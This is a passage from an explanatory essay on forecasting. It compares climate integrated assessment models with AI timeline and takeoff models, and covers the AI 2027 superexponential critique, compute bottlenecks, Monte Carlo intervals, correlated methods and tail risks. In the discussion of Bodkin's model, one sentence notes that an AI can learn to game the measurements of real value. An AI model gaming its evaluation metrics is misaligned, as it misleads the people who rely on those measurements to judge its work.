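Here k is a constant that depends on how long a transition takes, which Grubb and colleagues set at 30 years. With p = 0, this is ordinary DICE. With p = 1, the world pays to change its energy system but pays nothing extra to keep it changed, because clean technology ends up as cheap as fossil fuel. With the damage function unchanged, moving p from 0 to 1 raised the best level of initial spending from 0.055% of world output to about 0.3%, and warming stayed below 2.3°C. Grubb and colleagues think p is probably between 0.5 and 1, but they offer this as a suggestion for further research.

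Nordhaus had already addressed parts of this criticism. For the 2016 version, he recalibrated the cost curve to match those of other IAMs, which made emissions cuts slightly more expensive but changed only the coefficients. In 2002 he had gone further and built a version of DICE in which research spending lowers emissions per unit of output. In that version, emissions fell more slowly than in standard DICE. He has also warned that costs can fall as capacity grows without installation causing the fall.

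These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models make different assumptions about where cheaper technology comes from. If it comes from laboratory research, a planner may do better to fund research now and cut emissions later, but if it comes from building and using the equipment, early cuts make later ones cheaper. Adding "innovation" to DICE can therefore shift the recommended emissions cuts earlier or later.

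Cotra's biological anchors put algorithms on the same kind of fixed schedule, which Davidson replaced with a feedback loop.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI Futures Project's first timeline model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding job at a leading company as well as the best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's trend in time horizons. The forecasters gave a little under half the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a similar weight to an ordinary exponential.

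They described the superexponential curve in words and in code. A pseudonymous computational physicist derived the equation: titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, noted that the doubling times form a geometric series. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

t = T₀ · (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

As n grows without limit, t approaches T₀/α. The model's central values were 4.5 months for T₀ and 10% for α, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table compares this curve with an exponential with the same 15-minute starting point and first doubling time. The table leaves out the model's further speedup from AI's help with research.

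| Months from start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year the two are hard to tell apart, and after three years they differ by a factor of about 150.

The forecasters used the curve only until the time horizon reached the level they thought a superhuman coder would need, so the infinity alone doesn't ruin the forecast. Lifland put that level at ten years. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the exponential reaches it in 73 months and the superexponential in 37. A colleague chose a month and a half, which the curves reach in about 45 and 29 months respectively. The choice of curve therefore matters more when the threshold is higher.

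titotal's most striking objection is that T₀/α doesn't contain the starting time horizon. An AI that could manage only tasks of a nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting value in the forecasters' code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival of the superhuman coder moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in 2026.

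Lifland and his colleagues replied that anyone who lowers the starting value should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Lowering the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. If each of those takes one-ninth longer than the doubling after it, the first would take 16 years and the curve would take 163 years to reach infinity. This answers the objection about the starting point but doesn't show that the curve has the right shape. The date also still depends on α, which the original model set to 10% in every simulation. The curve would reach infinity in 90 months with an α of 5%, and in 30 months with an α of 15%.

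### What past data could and couldn't settle

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data. One was the superexponential with its three parameters free to vary, and the other was a different faster-than-exponential curve, also with three parameters. The difference in fit was negligible. By 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon, while the second gives a horizon of a few months. METR had only 11 data points at the time and had declined to fit anything more elaborate than an exponential. The forecasters agreed that many different lines fit the data, and said they liked this part of the critique.

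Running the model backwards was more useful. In the model, AI sped up research by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's median case, 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. The code filled in the values between them with a rule that gave about 3.1 at the halfway point. When titotal extended the same rule into the past, it gave about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools made researchers 40% slower that year.

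Lifland said this was a bug. He had meant to apply the rule only to the part of the speedup above 1x, which gives 1.9x at the halfway point and never falls below 1x in the past. The correction changed only the path between the two endpoints, but it delayed the median date by nine months. With other corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median for this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and titotal still disagree about whether a model with errors of this size was worth publishing.

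After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted the historical data much better than before and the exponential fitted worse. The forecasters say the good fit was partly luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

Their argument for superexponential growth rests mainly on the definition of a time horizon. A task's length is the time a person needs for it, so an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no longest task and an infinite time horizon. If AI gets that good with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve has to become vertical somewhere. They also argue that long projects all need the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-year project needs relatively little extra skill to do a two-year one.

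titotal expects the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and the world contains far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur might get through a one-week job by following instructions, but a one-year job usually needs someone with years of experience.

The argument from the definition is a good one for AI that already surpasses people, but it doesn't show whether the curve starts to bend at a time horizon of an hour, a month or a decade. Lifland guesses that the bend becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months, and he thinks the 10% formula bends too much at short horizons. He tried other functions but found none that was as simple and fit his intuitions better, so he kept the formula for the AI Futures Model, with a median value of 8% for its parameter. METR singled out this parameter for its effect on the date of the Automated Coder.

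titotal's critique also shows how a sensitivity test can miss the problem. A second version of the 2025 model started from scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off at a ceiling, and asked when AI would reach a score of 1.5, their estimate for the best human. Data from the rising part of such a curve say little about where the ceiling is, so they assumed a ceiling of 2.0. They reported that values from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. But all of those are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. The forecasters defended their ceiling as a reasonable judgement from the scores that people had achieved. They had in any case entered the date in the simulation by hand, with the fitted curve as one consideration, and they dropped this step from their later model.

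### When AI does all the research

The same geometric series appears in the equations for takeoff. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and E the total research effort so far. By the definition of r, S grows in proportion to E^r. Once AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, the effort added each month is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. With suitable units, these two statements combine into one equation:

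rate of growth of S = r · S^(2 − 1/r)

A small change in r near 1 changes the kind of curve as well as its steepness. At r = 1 the exponent is 1, and S grows exponentially. Above r = 1 the exponent is greater than 1, and S reaches infinity in a finite time. Below r = 1, S keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. At r = 0.8, for example, S eventually grows like the fourth power of time.

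The table shows how long ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) would take, using the earlier formula for the length of successive doublings, 2^(1/r − 1).

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, in first doublings | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | Infinite after 9.2 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | Steady doubling |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | Each doubling is slower |

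If the first doubling takes six months, the thousandfold gain takes about three years at r = 1.2 and about twelve years at r = 0.8. The time-horizon curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last follows the same pattern as r = 1.18.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 1.2 as their central estimate of r and consider values from 0.4 to 3.6. Ten doublings would take about 2.5 times as long as the first one at the top of that range and about 18,000 times as long at the bottom. The range leaves open whether progress would speed up at all, so forecasts from such models are often conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that superintelligence arrives in around a year in a toy model by Davidson, if software progress alone is enough for a runaway.

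Software has some maximum efficiency on a given chip, and at r = 1.2 the size of the takeoff depends on how far away that maximum is. The equation still shows no effect from that limit after ten doublings.

### Whether AI researchers can do without more chips

The growth equation also assumes that twice as many AI researchers produce twice as much research. They may not, because AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. In a common formula, research output R depends on labour L and computing power K:

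R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L · K. The table shows how much research output rises as labour increases while computing power stays fixed.

| Increase in labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
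| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |

A company that doubled its research staff would struggle to tell which value of σ fit its results. But takeoff models apply the formula to far larger increases in labour, where different values of σ give very different results. With σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI labour could only double research output, while with σ = 2 there is no such ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ by fitting two versions of the formula to about a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The first version uses the total computing power available for research. In that version, labour and computing power came out as good substitutes, which supports a runaway. The second allows for the growing size of the best models, on the theory that useful experiments have to be run near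 that size and so need more and more computing power. In that version, the two inputs came out as complements, meaning that a shortage of chips would hold research back however many AI researchers there were.

The answer changes what a given r means. Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour is a middle case, with σ = 1. If research effort grows only as S^0.55, rather than in proportion to S, then at r = 1.2 each doubling takes longer than the last, and ten doublings take 28 times as long as the first instead of 6.3 times. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 1.8. This may be too pessimistic, since better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. Anyone who combines an estimate of r from one paper with a labour weight from another needs to check that both papers count the same things as research effort.

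### Splitting research taste in two

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have compared several equations themselves. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, Lifland and colleagues forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. An exponential fitted to staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028, and the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated gave late 2027. The full AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that matched the current speedup, gave February 2027.

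These methods use different data as well as different equations, so the range of roughly 16 months doesn't come from the equations alone. Each of the three extrapolations extends a single overall measure of how good AI is at research or how much it helps. They could therefore agree with one another and all be wrong if AI improves quickly at some parts of research and slowly at others.

In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) built a variant of the forecasters' model to explore that possibility, with help from the AI model Claude Fable 5.2. In Bodkin's model, AI researchers run small experiments and then try the best result at full scale. The full-scale result has value only if it improves what people actually want from the system. "Transfer" is the share of the small-scale gain that survives at full scale, and "validity" is how well the full-scale measurements track real value. Choosing experiments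 that do well on either takes research taste.

Bodkin argues that AI will learn to judge transfer much faster than validity. A company soon finds out whether a small-scale gain survived, so it can train AI on the results. Real value takes longer to show and is harder to measure, and an AI can learn to game the measurements. In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin keeps that rate for transfer and uses half a standard deviation for validity.

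With the slower rate for validity, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives in February 2029. With three standard deviations for both rates, it arrives in June 2027, a month before the AI Futures Project's median. Bodkin also added a model of how researchers divide their time, but this barely changes the forecast when the two rates are equal, so almost all of the 20-month delay comes from the slower rate.

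Other evidence supports the direction of this change better than its size. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will reach a time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Horizons on real research work appear to be far shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

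But a large gap today is compatible with either of Bodkin's rates, because they describe how fast AI's judgement of validity improves. To estimate that speed, a company would have to record, over several generations of models, how often the changes its AI researchers favoured helped users as much as internal measurements had suggested.

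## Judging how much precision a forecast has earned

Changing an input or an equation shows how far a forecast can move, but not how likely each result is. To get probabilities, modellers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a probability distribution for each uncertain input, draw a random value from each, run the model and record the result. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution of results. The range that leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of results is an 80% interval.

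The three-input uplift formula is simple enough to try this on. This example keeps Kokotajlo's medians and assumes, for illustration, an 80% chance that each input is within a given factor of his figure: four for the speed AI adds today, two for the added speed at the threshold, and 1.5 for the doubling time. The simulation then gives a median wait of about 21 months and an 80% interval of about 9 to 38 months, or May 2027 to October 2029.

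A million draws would estimate the interval's endpoints more precisely than a thousand, but every draw uses the same formula. If AI can make engineers twenty times faster without replacing them, all million answers are wrong for the same reason. The interval reflects parameter uncertainty, provided the input ranges are sensible, but not structural uncertainty.

A forecast's interval can also leave out scenario uncertainty, which Cai (2025) treats as a separate category in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*. This is doubt about the paths that a modeller takes as given, such as future population. For AI, one such path is how far governments and companies hold development back. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so its intervals exclude every future with a deliberate slowdown.

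### The charge of false precision

Pindyck argues that IAMs create an illusory perception of "knowledge and precision," and that Monte Carlo simulation doesn't fix this because, besides the problems with the equations, nobody knows the right distributions for the inputs. In earlier work, he compared three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming. He also cites the "Limits to Growth" models of the early 1970s, which combined growth rates with a few simple assumptions about running out of resources. He thinks people trusted those models partly because solving them required a computer.

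One reasonable reply is to treat the probabilities as judgements, like the odds an informed scientist would accept in a bet. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) do this in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, the largest study of uncertainty across IAMs. On this view, a simulation calculates what someone with certain beliefs about the inputs should believe about the output, if they also accept the equations. It adds no new evidence about the climate, but it is useful because hardly anyone can combine several distributions in their head.

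Readers can mistake a precisely computed result for a precise forecast. When Gillingham and colleagues repeated their simulation twenty times, with a million draws each time, the median warming for 2100 had a standard error of 0.03%, or about a thousandth of a degree. The medians of the six models they used differed by up to 0.6°C, ranging from 3.6°C to 4.2°C.

### Six climate models with the same uncertain inputs

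The six models were DICE, FUND, GCAM, IGSM, MERGE and WITCH. Some are too slow to run thousands of times, so each team ran its model on a grid of 125 cases, combining five values each for population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity. Gillingham and colleagues fitted a quadratic formula to each model's results and ran the million draws through the formulas. Every model got the same spread of inputs around its own baseline. The spread for productivity growth, which had the most influence on most results, came from a survey of economists with 13 complete replies.

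They then compared the differences between the models' average results with the total spread, using ratios of standard deviations. The last column squares these ratios to give the share of the total variance that comes from differences between models, because variances sum to the total and standard deviations don't.

| Result | Spread between models ÷ total spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
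| World output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Warming, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Climate damage, 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

For most results, uncertainty about the three inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Judging the uncertainty in warming only from how much the models disagree would understate it by a factor of almost four.

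The social cost of carbon, which only three of the models calculate, is the exception. DICE gave a median of $18 a tonne in 2005 dollars, with an 80% interval of $7 to $41, and WITCH gave $15, with an interval of $10 to $21. FUND, which has a different damage function, gave $2, with an interval of $0.80 to $5.60. FUND's interval lies entirely below the other two, so a study that used only FUND would have reported a range that excluded both other medians.

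The models agree on warming and disagree where the damage function comes in. Their agreement doesn't show that structural uncertainty about warming is small, because an error common to all six models adds nothing to the spread between them. With every input at its baseline value, the six models project warming of between about 3.75°C and 4.25°C in 2100, and Gillingham and colleagues suspect that modellers had revised their baselines to agree after earlier comparison exercises. The agreement weakens away from the baseline. An extra degree of climate sensitivity adds two and a half times as much warming by 2100 in the most responsive model as in the least responsive.

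The ratios also depend on which inputs the study varied. It left out uncertainty about damages because half the models have no damage function. If it had varied the damage coefficients or the discount rate, parameters would have accounted for more of the spread in the social cost of carbon.

AI forecasting models also share assumptions. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, with updated data, gave median dates for human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that GATE gave 2034. Both models take their estimate of the computation needed for such an AI from Cotra's biological anchors. If Cotra's comparison with the brain is misleading, both dates are wrong for the same reason.

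### When three methods give the same date

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project got similar dates from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, which surprised the forecasters. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods had agreed "independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out where they led, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

The methods use different data. METR's tests, staff surveys and company accounts can each mislead in a different way, so an error in one should make that method's date differ from the others.

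But all three methods share much of the calculation. Each estimates how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, measured in effective compute or on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The same model then calculates when a company will reach that level, using the same projections of computing power and staff and the same equations for how AI speeds up research. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, calls the projections "somewhat rough" and notes that nobody had updated them since December. If computing power grows faster than projected, all three dates are too late.

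The forecasters also made the guesses behind the forecast. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is now rising by 15 points a year, implying tenfold annual growth. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, so they set its current rate at five to seven times a year. Suppose an Automated Coder corresponds to 100 times today's revenue. Revenue would reach that level in 24 months at tenfold annual growth, 28 at sevenfold and 34 at fivefold, so this one judgement can move the date by ten months. A forecaster who already expects a certain date could unconsciously choose the growth rate that produces it, and Lifland and colleagues admit they may have had this bias.

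A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each method has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 12 months, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two methods. The typical error of their average is

12 · √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

and the typical gap between two methods is 12 · √(2(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation ρ | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent methods | Typical gap between two methods |
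|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 months | 3 | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 9.8 months | 1.5 | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 11.2 months | 1.2 | 8 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 1 | 0 |

Averaging three methods cuts the typical error by over 40% if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The last column is a problem for anyone encouraged by agreement between methods, because methods that share their errors give similar dates whether or not those dates are right.

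Nobody has measured how correlated the three AI methods are. Gillingham and colleagues faced a similar problem with five published distributions for climate sensitivity, some of which drew on the same evidence. They couldn't estimate how much the studies depended on one another, so they used a single distribution rather than pool all five as if they were independent.

The AI Futures Project's way of combining its methods is also cautious. It takes a weighted mixture, in which each method is used for a set share of the simulations. A mixture of three identical distributions is as wide as any one of them, so agreement among the methods doesn't narrow the interval. Kokotajlo narrowed his final forecast by hand, but only slightly, which is about what strongly correlated methods would justify.

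Forecasts with close medians can still have wide intervals. METR suspected in February 2026 that even rough estimates of uplift would give much tighter intervals than time horizons do. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's August post, who quoted the project's website, the uplift method's output for Kokotajlo had a median of October 2027 and an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

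The forecasters also disagree with each other more than their methods might suggest. Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI had not moved closer together as those dates approached. Lifland agreed in the comments on his and his colleagues' post that this was "somewhat concerning".

Then METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress shifted all the forecasts at once. In August Kokotajlo, the forecaster expecting the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. This shows how far one new estimate can shift a whole set of forecasts when they all depend on the quantity being estimated. It doesn't refute the three methods, because they had agreed about an earlier milestone, the Automated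 Coder.

### From the model's output to a final view

The forecasters don't fully believe their model. The table compares some of its outputs with their all-things-considered forecasts.

| Forecast for the Automated Coder | Model output | All-things-considered |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025: median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025: 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Halstead, August 2026: chance by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
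| Halstead, August 2026: chance by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

In the AI Futures Project's December post, Lifland's main reasons were unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and the chance that a shortage of training data would slow progress. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions. Halstead listed several omissions, one of which suggested an earlier date, and then said the model's probabilities felt too confident.

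These adjustments are the closest thing the forecasts have to a measurement of structural doubt. If w is the chance that the model is badly wrong and q is the probability of an Automated Coder by the deadline in that case, then

final probability = (1 − w) · model probability + w · q

For Halstead's 60% by 2030, w has to be at least 14%, and it is that low only if q is zero. Setting both w and q to 20% also gives 60%, as does setting both to 50%. Someone who chooses 20% trusts the model and expects a long wait if it fails, while someone who chooses 50% has little faith in the model but would expect much the same date without it. Both could publish the same 60%, but they would react very differently to the discovery of a serious bug.

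Some adjustments can be justified in the same way as any other modelling step. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip production, and that effect should rule out some of the slowest takeoffs. Halstead therefore gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, picked at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, to allow for bottlenecks the model misses. The values are guesses, but anyone can dispute them, change them and run the simulation again.

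Past revisions can also help set the size of an adjustment. The AI Futures Model's median run put the arrival of the superhuman coder about five years later than the group's previous model had. The forecasters attribute about one year of this delay to new parameter values, another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the remaining three to changes in the equations, such as including the computing power that experiments need. They say improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. An adjustment of a year and a half for further mistakes looks modest, given that new equations have just moved the date by three years.

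A forecaster's record is harder to use. Lifland notes that he put the superhuman coder in 2030 when the earlier model's output was December 2028, and that by late 2025 his own date looked better. He took this as support for adjusting again, though by less, because the new model was better tested. But if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the old model's date will have been closer. A single past adjustment is weak evidence for the next one when the date that looks better could change within a year.

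What remains, such as Halstead's sense that 70% is too high, can't be justified to someone who doesn't share it. A forecaster can still report it separately, with its direction and size, so that readers can remove it.

### How far to round, and what to report

A forecast should be no more precise than the uncertainty about its equations allows. Forecasters can check how far the median moves when they make changes they consider reasonable, such as using another equation or method or applying their own final adjustment, and then round the median to a unit about as large as the biggest shift.

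Lifland's December adjustment was about a year and a half, so his median supports "the early 2030s" better than "mid-2032". For Kokotajlo, the simple uplift formula gives May 2028, while the uplift version of the full model gives October 2027. That seven-month gap is too large to justify a forecast to the nearest month. New data can move a date further, as it did in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

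Overly precise figures can lead readers to interpret noise. Kokotajlo moved his August forecast one month earlier to reflect a fourth method. A reader of the same AI Futures Project post asked why his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was December 2028 when his median for the more advanced Top-Expert-Dominating AI was November 2028. Rounding both to 2028 would remove the apparent inconsistency. Readers also argued over whether a fall from 25% to 23% in one of his probabilities meant anything. Halstead's adjustments were about ten percentage points each, which suggests rounding probabilities near the middle of the scale to the nearest five or ten points. Small probabilities need finer steps, since rounding 3% down to zero removes the risk from the forecast.

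The measurements that go into the models need the same treatment. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those endpoints are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra, who now works at METR, says she doesn't take the specific number literally.

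Whether to give a date, a range or a probability depends on what the reader will do with it.

- A single date is best kept for comparing two runs of the same model. Many errors affect both runs equally and partly cancel, so a difference of months, or even days, can mean something when the arrival date itself is uncertain by years.
- A range suits someone who has to prepare for early and late arrival alike. It should come with its probability and a note on whether it covers only the inputs or also doubt about the equations.
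- A probability by a stated deadline suits a decision that has a deadline. It also works better when the distribution has a long right tail. Lifland's 80% interval in December ran from mid-2027 to 2085, which is an honest range but gives a planner little to work with.

Halstead's August forecast can take the last form, as about a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by the start of 2030 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. That figure includes a cut of ten percentage points for doubts about the model.

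## Reading the tails

For some decisions, the outcomes outside an 80% interval matter more than everything inside it. Suppose a hazard has a 90% chance of costing the world 2% of its income, a 9% chance of costing 10% and a 1% chance of costing 90%. The median loss is 2%. The average is

0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 1.8% + 0.9% + 0.9% = 3.6%

Half of this comes from the two rarer cases, which don't affect the median. If the worst case became twice as likely, with the added probability taken from the mildest, the median would stay at 2% and the average would rise by about a quarter.

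Even the average loss can understate the hazard, because an extra dollar matters more to people who have lost nearly everything. Economists often assume that halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. On that assumption, the 1% case accounts for 76% of the lost well-being, and the hazard as a whole is as bad as a certain loss of 10.6% of the world's income.

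### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, who proposed the steeper damage curve, argued in his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this kind of calculation may have no finite answer. He called this result the dismal theorem.

The argument starts from how much consumption people would give up today to have one more unit for certain in the future. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, that amount is proportional to the average of

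C^(−η)

where η measures how quickly an extra unit gains value as people get poorer. With η at 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth.

The average depends on how likely very low values of C are. If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with a known spread, the average is finite. But nobody knows the spread for a warming planet, so we have to estimate it from limited data, and accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate gives the distribution a fat tail. With a known spread, an outcome four standard deviations below the mean has a probability of 0.003%. With a spread estimated from five observations, the probability is about 0.5%. At ten standard deviations, the probability is less than 1 in 10^23 with a known spread and about 1 in 12,000 with the estimated one. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains much fatter than a bell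 curve's for any finite number of observations.

The last step is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the value of an extra unit of consumption in that outcome. The table does this for two invented distributions with the same probability of a tenfold fall in consumption.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: product | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: product |
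|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 6 | 1 in 10^8 | 0.0001 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 0.012% | 123 | 1 in 10^18 | 10^−12 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 0.004% | 3,906 | 1 in 10^32 | 10^−24 |

Every row after the first is negligible with the thin tail, but with the fat tail each row adds more than all the rows above it, so the total grows without limit.

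Weitzman avoided an infinite total by putting a floor under consumption, which he linked to the value people place on avoiding death. The total then depends on the floor. In the table it is about 7 with a floor at 1/100, 130 at 1/1,000 and 4,000 at 1/10,000, and no data can show which floor is right. He argued that an economist who reports one precise figure for the benefit of cutting emissions has made an assumption about the tail, often without noticing. He didn't conclude that the world should spend everything it has on cutting emissions.

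### Finite losses, learning and tipping points

Nordhaus replied the same year, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. For example, if the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^a, the average value of an extra unit is finite whenever a is greater than η. With η at 2, the average is finite if a is 3 but infinite if a is 1.5. Weitzman's tail is fatter than any of these, so the average is infinite for every positive η.

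Nordhaus also found the second condition implausible. It implies that people would give up almost everything to remove an arbitrarily small chance of losing all consumption, and societies don't treat other remote catastrophes that way. When he put extreme values into DICE, a catastrophe occurred only when climate sensitivity was high, damages were very steep and societies failed to cut emissions.

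Later work weakened the theorem further. In 2011 Pindyck showed that if there is a limit to how bad things can get, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. David Kelly and Zhuo Tan found in 2015 that people can learn about the tail faster than about the climate sensitivity, because each year of ordinary warming is evidence against the most extreme values.

These replies remove the infinity, but the size of the answer still depends on where the floor is, which they don't establish. Learning helps only if the evidence arrives before the damage is irreversible.

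A model can also have a thin tail because its equations leave out catastrophes. In *The economics of immense risk, urgent action and radical change* (2022), Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argue that IAMs omit or understate tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or the dieback of the Amazon, along with the migration and conflict that could follow. They would rather set a limit on warming first and then use models to find a good way of staying within it.

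Economists have since tried to add what the models left out. In 2021, Simon Dietz and three colleagues combined published studies of eight tipping points and found that together they raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with roughly a 10% chance of more than doubling it. That estimate covers only the tipping points and consequences that researchers had already modelled.

### The early tail of an AI forecast

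Suppose two forecasters both give 2030 as the median date for an Automated Coder, but the first gives a 5% chance of arrival before 2028 and the second gives 20%. A government is deciding whether to start protecting AI companies against theft, a job that will take until 2028. If an early arrival without that protection would cost L, starting now is worth up to 0.05 × L on the first forecast and 0.20 × L on the second. The government should be willing to pay four times as much if it accepts the second forecast, even though the median is the same.

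The early tail consists mostly of simulations in which several inputs are favourable at once, so its size depends on whether those inputs vary together. If two inputs each have a 10% chance of taking a very fast value, both do so in 1% of simulations when they are independent and in up to 10% when they share a cause. Today's coding uplift and its doubling time share a source, so drawing them separately can make the early tail too thin even if each range is sensible.

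The equations also affect the tails. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began explicitly simulating the training of each leading AI model, because a company gets the full benefit of better algorithms only after it has trained a model with them. The change lowered the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. Leaving this step out had made the bad tail too fat, whereas Stern and Stiglitz worry that omissions make it too thin.

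### The late tail

The average waiting time for an AI milestone can be infinite for much the same reason as in Weitzman's theorem. In the three-input uplift formula, Kokotajlo's medians require 4.2 doublings at 2.4 a year, which takes 21 months. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 4.8 doublings a year. The median wait is still 21 months, but there is a 10% chance of waiting more than about nine years and a 1% chance of waiting more than about 88. The average is infinite because rates close to zero give enormous waits. Forecasters can avoid this problem by reporting medians and percentiles. The problem is also less serious than in climate economics, since a very late arrival isn't a catastrophe.

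The late tail depends heavily on obstacles the models leave out. The AI Futures Model assumes training data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland expects modelling data separately would delay the milestones a bit, at least if AI-generated data can't fully replace human data. Halstead suggests the limit might instead be how far people can rely on an AI's judgement and honesty. If those improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift could start growing more slowly before AI can take over coding.

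War and regulation are harder to include because they don't follow from any trend in AI, but they can enlarge a forecast's late tail even when they hardly move its median. If a forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 and 90% by 2040, adding a 10% chance of a halt that delays everything by ten years lowers the chance of arrival by 2030 to 45%. The chance of arrival after 2040 rises from 10% to 14%, a 40% increase.

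Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, draws the practical conclusion in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that plans needing more time than 2027 allows are bad, and so are plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

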